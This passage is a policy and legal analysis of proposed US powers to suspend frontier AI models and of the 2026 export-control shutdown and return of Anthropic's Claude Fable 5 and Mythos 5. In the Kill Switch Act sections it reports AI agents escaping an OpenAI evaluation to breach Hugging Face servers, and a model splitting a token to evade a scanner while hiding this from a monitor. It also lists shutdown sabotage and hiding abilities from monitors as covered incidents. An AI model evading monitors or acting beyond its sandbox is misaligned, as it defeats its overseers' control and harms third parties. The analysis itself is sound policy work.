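If the developer makes its request on day 10, seven days after the decision would be day 47, so the 45-day limit applies first. A request must arrive by day 7 to bring the latest end date forward. A developer that hurries gains at most a week and has less time to prepare its evidence. The Secretary would be wise to issue the final order before the last day, because it is valid only if the provisional order is still in effect, and the bill leaves unclear whether an order that lapses "upon" day 45 is still in effect during that day.

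The government could lose the case if it missed the hearing deadline. If the Secretary had not decided by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could follow. The Secretary could then issue a second provisional order against much the same activity only if it rested on materially different facts.

### Court review, exclusivity and penalties

Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act violates the Constitution. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions judicial review of orders but not this delay. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and issued nothing further, the developer would apparently never get a ruling on whether the order had been lawful.

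After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the judge paused it. The judge could set it aside if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential standard, a judge mainly checks whether the Secretary had the legal power and gave sound reasons. Either side would then have 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

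The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders, so the government might never tell the public about a provisional order. Committees of both chambers would receive a copy of every order within three days.

In exchange for this new power, the government would give up all other means of limiting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 would bind every federal official, including the President. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described that use of export control laws as unprecedented. An order issued outside section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

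The restriction depends on the government's reasons, though. Officials who cited a lesser danger, such as spying that could not cause mass casualties, would fall outside the clause. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. Informal requests are even harder to police. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a private request to delay a launch. But a company that agreed to such a request would probably not want to sue.

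Anyone who violates an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A company with more than $3.65 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $10 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop a large developer from defying an order on its main product. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

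### The AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act assumes that a developer can stop its model when ordered to. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9917), would make developers prepare for such an order. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to issue a rule on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment. Covered companies would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, block a risky account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

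When writing the rule, the department would have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien, Ee and Williams used for similar measures in 2023. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models.

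The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue orders only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. An incident can also qualify without injury, for example if a model sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions or abilities from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Before acting, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

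The two bills differ in who issues an order and what would justify it. Commerce could act on a forecast of disaster, while Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident, though the incident could be small. The OpenAI model that split an authentication token in two to get past a scanner had hidden its action from a monitor, which sounds like a covered incident, but the Homeland Security bill would not cover that model because OpenAI was only using it internally.

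The bill would apply only to companies that offer the technology to others and meet its thresholds for computing costs and the previous year's revenue. CISA would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then annually, so it could extend them to new or unreleased models.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the department that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary's silence would eventually end the suspension. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit at any time in the first 60 days, so it could get to court much sooner than it could under one of Commerce's provisional orders. But Homeland Security's orders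 would have no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for lifting one once the danger has passed.

The fines would be higher than Commerce's, at up to $20 million for each day a company defied an order. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability, could bring fines of up to $2 million per day. The department would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either fine.

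### Whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach

Lawmakers presented the Kill Switch Act as a response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes him as saying that AI was moving "to AI that takes actions". The bill's text is dated 13 July, before the breach became public, so the breach almost certainly did not shape its wording. The breach may not even be a covered incident under the bill.

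The main obstacle to applying the bill to the breach is that it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation in which it had prompted its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks. Fox News therefore concluded that the bill would "probably not" have applied.

The government could reasonably counter that the test ended once the agents were outside OpenAI's control. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that the phrase "other structured testing" has no such limit and that the agents were still trying to solve the problem OpenAI had set them.

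Even if the government won that argument, it would have to show that the event was one of the listed incidents. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but nothing close to $100 million in damage. The best fit is probably the bill's loss-of-control category, which includes a model changing safety restrictions without permission. But that category covers models pursuing an unintended goal, and OpenAI maintained that its agents had stayed focused on the evaluation.

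Coverage would also be a problem. One of the two models involved had not been released, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a 2026 model with no 2025 revenue. OpenAI would meet the revenue test only if "technology" meant its whole GPT line.

Congress could fix the testing problem by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment. Under a broader exclusion, a company might avoid an order by describing a dangerous run as an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable exclusion in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it covers development and internal use directly. Under that bill, the Secretary could have treated the breach as evidence about what the agents might do next, but would still have had to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

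### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic set out its own position in the Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework called for developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain security programmes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the rules would cover only companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million per year from AI or spend more than $1 billion per year on AI research. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, these rules would cover a company that builds powerful models but has not yet sold them, because of the spending test.

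Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill. According to Reuters's account of that story, published by CNA as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the bill covers fewer dangers. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, so a model that helped someone build a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify.

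Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. To suspend the model, the department would need an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model, but Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has said that it would not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls". The two are hard to reconcile. If export controls survived in full, officials who expected a judge to refuse a suspension could use those instead, and the need for court approval would protect developers much less than it appears to.

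Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Cimino has said Anthropic is still revising it. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, a change Anthropic made after the summer's incidents.

### Should an agency or a court decide?

Supporters of an agency order mainly argue that it is faster than going to court. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. Cimino had compared the draft to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. If a model is helping attackers disable a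 power grid, a day spent persuading a judge could allow serious harm.

But judges can also act quickly. Mowshowitz noted that the Secretary of Labor can ask a court to restrain an imminent danger at a workplace and get a temporary order before the employer has heard of the case. He dismissed this as the same approach "with a fig leaf". If Anthropic's draft allowed similar orders, the two routes might differ by only a few hours.

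The amount of evidence the government needs at the start may then matter more than speed. For a provisional order, the Secretary of Commerce needs only a preliminary determination. A judge would want proof, and Cimino acknowledged complaints that the draft sets too high a burden. Much of the proof would come from an evaluator the developer had chosen and paid. Mowshowitz warned that this evaluator might be the government's only source of information inside the company. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

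The main argument for requiring a court order is that it would protect developers from arbitrary suspensions. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its products. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures and said that they appeared arbitrary and capricious, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. An official who wanted to punish a developer could do far more damage by suspending its best model, and might only have to threaten a suspension to make the company agree to something else. If suspension required a court order, the official could threaten only to ask a judge for one.

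The FRONTIER Act answers this concern with written reasons, a hearing and limits on repeat orders, but these protections might come too late. The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A provisional order of that length from the Secretary would have ended before any hearing decision was due, even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day. No court could have reviewed it. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon alleged unlawful retaliation, and the bill's exception for constitutional claims doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order was retaliatory. Judges might hear such a claim anyway, because they usually require very clear wording before they accept that Congress has barred it.

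But a court would not always protect the developer. MeriTalk reports that a D.C. Circuit panel, unlike the court in California, declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions on Anthropic. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would send disputes to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Judges there may be reluctant to second-guess officials who claim that a model threatens national security, especially when the evidence is secret and technical.

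Mowshowitz suspects Anthropic of putting its business interests first. The company does have an interest in making suspensions harder to order, but that doesn't make the retaliation problem any less real. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, and wants a formal process that developers could quickly challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act would create a formal process, but developers would have to wait to challenge it.

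A better compromise, which none of the three proposals contains, may be an agency order that takes effect at once but lapses after about seven days unless a judge extends it. The government could then stop a dangerous model within hours, but it would have to convince someone independent before the suspension had done most of its commercial damage. Under this rule, the June suspension would have needed a judge's approval by 19 June. A week is very little time to judge a technical dispute, so the judge might at first check only whether the evidence was plausible, then examine it fully within a month. Some harmless models would stay suspended for that month, but this still seems preferable to 45 days without any court review.

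### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was law in December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Lieu had said in an August interview that he wanted it passed by the end of the year, according to his office's summary, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford listed the FRONTIER Act among the proposals before Congress. On 5 November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an "early, private draft". The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reported in October that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks.

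The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The sponsors of the two House bills would then have to reintroduce them, and could change the wording.

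## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department had none of these proposed powers in June 2026, but it still used a letter about exports to force Anthropic to shut down two models for more than two weeks. No published rule set out what would justify such a letter or what would end the shutdown, so Anthropic had to negotiate the models' return.

### From launch to shutdown

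Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as two versions of one model, which the company considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 was for the public and had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The most important included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the answer if it looks like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

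According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. CEPA, a think tank, describes Fable 5 as "reviewed and cleared by the government", but "cleared" seems too strong, because Executive Order 14409 was then a week old and provided only for a voluntary review that the agencies had yet to design.

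Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company, who says officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) instead describes the 90 minutes as the deadline for complying with the directive, so it is unclear whether the deadline came before the letter or with it.

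The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### An export licence for one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which limit what American companies may send abroad. Most of these rules apply to everyone who exports a listed item, but BIS can inform a single company, through a confidential "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no public notice or comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

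Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinting Bloomberg's report). He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

An export licence is narrower than the licences in the AI bills, because it permits particular transfers rather than a whole business. Lutnick's order was formally a restriction, under which Anthropic could still offer both models to American citizens and permanent residents.

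The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, a company in San Francisco that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa has exported the code to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the rule.

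To comply without a full shutdown, Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality that evening, and it had no reliable way to do so. An internet address may show roughly where someone is, but not whether they are a U.S. citizen. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, potentially including people it needed to repair the safeguards.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew all this and used export law to take the model away from Americans too. Its main evidence is an official's remark to Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The remark does suggest an aim beyond keeping foreigners out. If it reflected Commerce's view, Anthropic could not have ended the restriction through repairs alone, because the government would also have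 needed to finish strengthening its security.

HSF Kramer notes that before the controls ended, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. This data might let Anthropic obey a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign nationals, which would spare American customers but treat everyone else worse than in June.

### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

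The administration objected as much to Anthropic's behaviour as to the flaw. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the export controls. Officials had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order, and they felt that the company then dismissed their concerns. The official also heard that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. The source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

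*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with a harsher one from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the bypass gave users a working "cyber weapon".

The two accounts of the phone calls may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have been willing to repair Fable 5 but unwilling to take it down during the repair. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily, which fits this explanation.

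Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". On 12 June it said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on that basis, and warned that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

Anthropic said on 30 June that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had revealed nothing beyond routine defensive work.

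Anthropic ran this comparison itself, on models it had picked, and it didn't mention the exploit code in its 12 June statement. But the government has published less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the order. But if the department's own testers thought the original safeguards were strong, Commerce should explain why the controls lasted as long as they did.

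Anthropic's comparison, if correct, badly weakens the case for singling out Fable 5. It doesn't show that officials were unreasonable on the first evening, when they knew that one technique worked but couldn't be sure what else it would unlock. Anthropic had also held back the earlier Mythos Preview from the public as too dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus on such warnings: "eventually a government takes you at your word". On these grounds, a precautionary stop of a few days would be easier to defend than one of 18 days.

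Some observers suspected that the order was revenge, because Anthropic had angered the Pentagon by refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that a federal judge ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. That ruling concerned other officials and a different measure, the supply chain label. It makes the suspicion more reasonable, but nobody has produced evidence that Commerce sent its letter for the same reason. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been a disproportionate response to one.

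### The limited return of Mythos 5

On 18 June, with both models still offline, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the order, how long the decision would take and who would make it. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first. They wanted answers by 26 June. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced their own suspension bills the following month.

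On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as finding "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards" for some users. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. According to Bove, the list had more than 100 organisations, including American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

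Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who could use the underlying model, because it could check a list of a hundred organisations but not the general public. But the exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff mentioned only Mythos 5. As worded, it let the company's foreign engineers work with Mythos 5 again, but they still needed a licence for Fable 5, the model they were trying to repair.

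### What preceded the full return

Lutnick rescinded the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, first on its own services and then on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As far as the published accounts show, Anthropic never obtained an export licence. Commerce first exempted some users from the licence requirement and then dropped it.

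The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would withstand a new one.

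In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep these promises or if circumstances changed.

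Anthropic's own list was longer. The company offered designated officials early access to new models with important national security capabilities and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help test them. It promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to share its threat reports before publication. It also said it would set up teams for joint research, give the government computing power for tests, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

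| Measure | Who named it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A licence before any foreign national gets access | Commerce, 12 June | Legal requirement until 30 June, with exemptions for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Reporting risks and malicious activity; working with the government on releases | Commerce, 30 June | Promises by Anthropic; Commerce may reimpose controls if it breaks them |
| New classifier for Fable 5 | Anthropic, 30 June | Anthropic made the change; no published order required it |
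| Early access for government testers, threat reports, joint research, computing power | Anthropic, 30 June | Offers, some of which overlap with the promises Commerce cited |
| A common scale for the severity of jailbreaks; a scheme for outside researchers to report them | Anthropic, 30 June | Offers to the industry as a whole |

Commerce formally required only a licence. The three promises in Lutnick's letter were only partly voluntary, because Anthropic agreed to them while its best product was offline and could lose the product again by breaking them. But the company might have agreed to much of this anyway. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the order. Anthropic had also already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

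Commerce has not published any standard that explains why it restricted Fable 5 in June and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* both said it was unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the department. There also seems to be no public version of Amazon's report or CAISI's test results. Withholding the details of a working bypass is sensible, but Commerce could have published the level of protection it wanted without revealing them.

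The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners would partly address this problem. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can obtain the technique. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same things as the Amazon bypass made possible, so the bypass would score very low on the first measure. A government could consider suspending a model when a jailbreak scores above a set threshold, though it would need its own testers to check the developer's scoring.

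### Effects on customers

Some subscribers lost most of the included access they had expected. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic would include Fable 5 in its paid plans until 22 June and then charge for it separately. The shutdown came on the fourth day of those two weeks. After the return, Anthropic included the model again for one week, but subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it.

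Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had a harder problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to search for every tool that called the model, including tools that switched to the newest version automatically. Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute, but the firm warned that a customer might first have to check its contracts, data rules and own tests of the replacement. This advice concerned likely problems and doesn't show how many companies had them.

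According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that the ban was hampering defensive work. If the bypass really exposed only routine defensive abilities, the order took them from defenders while attackers could get them from other models.

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, documented its losses more fully than any other customer. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, and argued that a company could never recover the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary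 block in the meantime. These were a plaintiff's claims, and the published reports of the suit include no figure from Legion for its losses.

Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he sued because he thought the order set a dangerous precedent. He saw nothing to stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI or any other developer. Anthropic did not join the case and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the controls ended (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

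### Whether the order was lawful

The main legal question is whether a company exports a hosted model when it lets a foreigner use it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might control. The weights are the clearest case, but ordinary users never receive them. The model's answers might sometimes count as controlled "technology", for example if they contain information necessary to build a regulated cyber tool. Using the model is the weakest case, because export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use over the internet.

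Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, when the text of the letter was still secret. Bloomberg published the text the next day, and it showed that the letter targeted the models themselves and all foreign access to them. The government's authority for such an order was weaker than it would have been for one limited to weights or to dangerous answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is difficult to treat use of Fable 5 as a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS took the view that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user gets answers to prompts but never sees the weights, design or code. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own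 model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it, so it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model.

Commerce's own record also counts against it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. They were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access. This suggests that BIS lacks that power but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass laws to remove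 doubt about a power that an agency already has.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, neither of which fits the ban easily. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for this worry, but finds no precedent for a worldwide rule that covers every foreigner. The ban applied to a nurse in Canada as well as to a Russian intelligence officer. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that they believed this law required. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an "is informed"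 letter did not need one.

The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, but Commerce would have a much stronger case for barring foreign staff from the weights. Judges might still defer to officials on a national security question, but the dispute ended before any judge had to decide.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it began with a "limited preview" for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Stack's *OpenAI releases 'our strongest model yet'* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. The administration approved a broad launch about twelve days later.

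The delay was about a third shorter than Anthropic's 18-day shutdown and did much less visible damage. No customer had built products on GPT-5.6, so nobody had to replace it at short notice, and the small group could keep using it while testing continued. OpenAI could also present the limits as its own launch plan. Its customers still went nearly two weeks without a better model, which was a real loss even though few people would have noticed it.

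A request before launch is also harder to challenge. Legion could sue over a dated, signed order that cited a statute, while a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 could have objected only to OpenAI's agreement with the government. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default" and asked for a "repeatable process" for future releases.

Critics had inferred that OpenAI agreed because of what had just happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony partly supports this. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. He didn't say that anyone had threatened OpenAI, but he oversees export controls and was openly describing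 them as the penalty for not volunteering.

### Suspension without published criteria

Commerce never said what would end the restriction, so Anthropic could not meet a set standard and then demand that the restriction be lifted. It therefore had good reason to offer more than a fix for the bypass. The new classifier addressed the bypass, but most of Anthropic's promises concerned other matters, including models that did not yet exist. The government still had influence after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, when neither model needed a licence, Anthropic was still working with officials on which other Glasswing partners would regain access to Mythos 5.

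This flexibility let Commerce restore the model to trusted users within two weeks, because it did not have to write a general rule first. A fixed test might have taken longer to pass. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". However, the next developer can tell from this case that a jailbreak report can lead to a shutdown, but not how serious the jailbreak must be, what repair is good enough or whether a comparable flaw in a rival's model would lead to the same order. That uncertainty may lead the developer to hold back a safe model or delay sharing evidence of a flaw that officials could use against it.

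HSF Kramer suggests that negotiation may bring developers faster and better results than a lawsuit. Negotiation was fast here, but nobody knows how quickly a court would have acted. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won a temporary block in the same month it sued. We also don't know whether the suspension prevented any attacks, because nobody has published evidence of misuse before it or of attempts it stopped. Anthropic hosted both models, so switching them off was easy.

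Anthropic was also an unusual company to suspend. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government, as Rozenshtein noted, had to worry that a long ban would shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Both sides were eager to settle quickly. A small developer with one model and a few months of cash could not have counted on the same urgency from Commerce, and might have run out of money before learning what the department wanted.

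## How reinstatement is reviewed

Anthropic got Fable 5 back after 18 days, but Commerce never published the standard the company had to meet. A licensing law could spare the next developer that uncertainty by setting out in advance who decides on a model's return and on what evidence. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, has fairly detailed rules on this. There is practical experience in aviation and medicine, where American regulators have returned a grounded airliner and a withdrawn drug to use after long reviews.

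### Three routes back

A suspended model can return through lapse, rescission or fresh approval. The routes differ most in what happens if everybody does nothing.

When an order lapses, the developer may restart without showing anyone that it has removed the fault. This protects the developer from a slow or hostile authority, but it could also put a dangerous model back in service because an official missed a deadline. Rescission requires the authority to act, so a suspension with no end date, like the June controls on Anthropic, could continue forever if the authority never acts.

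Fresh approval is the most demanding route for a developer, who must apply as if for a new or amended product. The product stays off the market unless the authority approves it. A regulator might require this after a revocation, or when a repair has changed the product so much that the old approval no longer describes it.

| Route | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Nobody | The model may return |
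| Rescission | The authority, often after the developer applies | The suspension continues until it lapses, if it ever does |
| Fresh approval | The developer applies and the authority approves | The model stays out of use |

A law can allow an order either to lapse or to be rescinded. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask the Secretary of Commerce to rescind an order without waiting for it to lapse.

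### Rescission under the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary would have to state in the order the criteria for rescinding it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary could still issue an order if no such action existed. The bill doesn't require the criteria to be measurable, so an order that required only "adequate safeguards" might satisfy it, and would leave a developer knowing little more than Anthropic knew in June.

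Section 8(g) would require the Secretary to rescind an order if the developer had met the criteria or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, even with the criteria unmet. For example, the Secretary might suspend a model because it can exploit a flaw in hospital equipment, and require the developer to add a filter that blocks such requests before the model can return. If the manufacturers repair all the equipment before the filter is ready, the danger is gone and the model should return.

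The duty also applies to parts of an order. If a model would be safe when used by a hundred vetted organisations but not by the general public, the Secretary would have to let those organisations use it.

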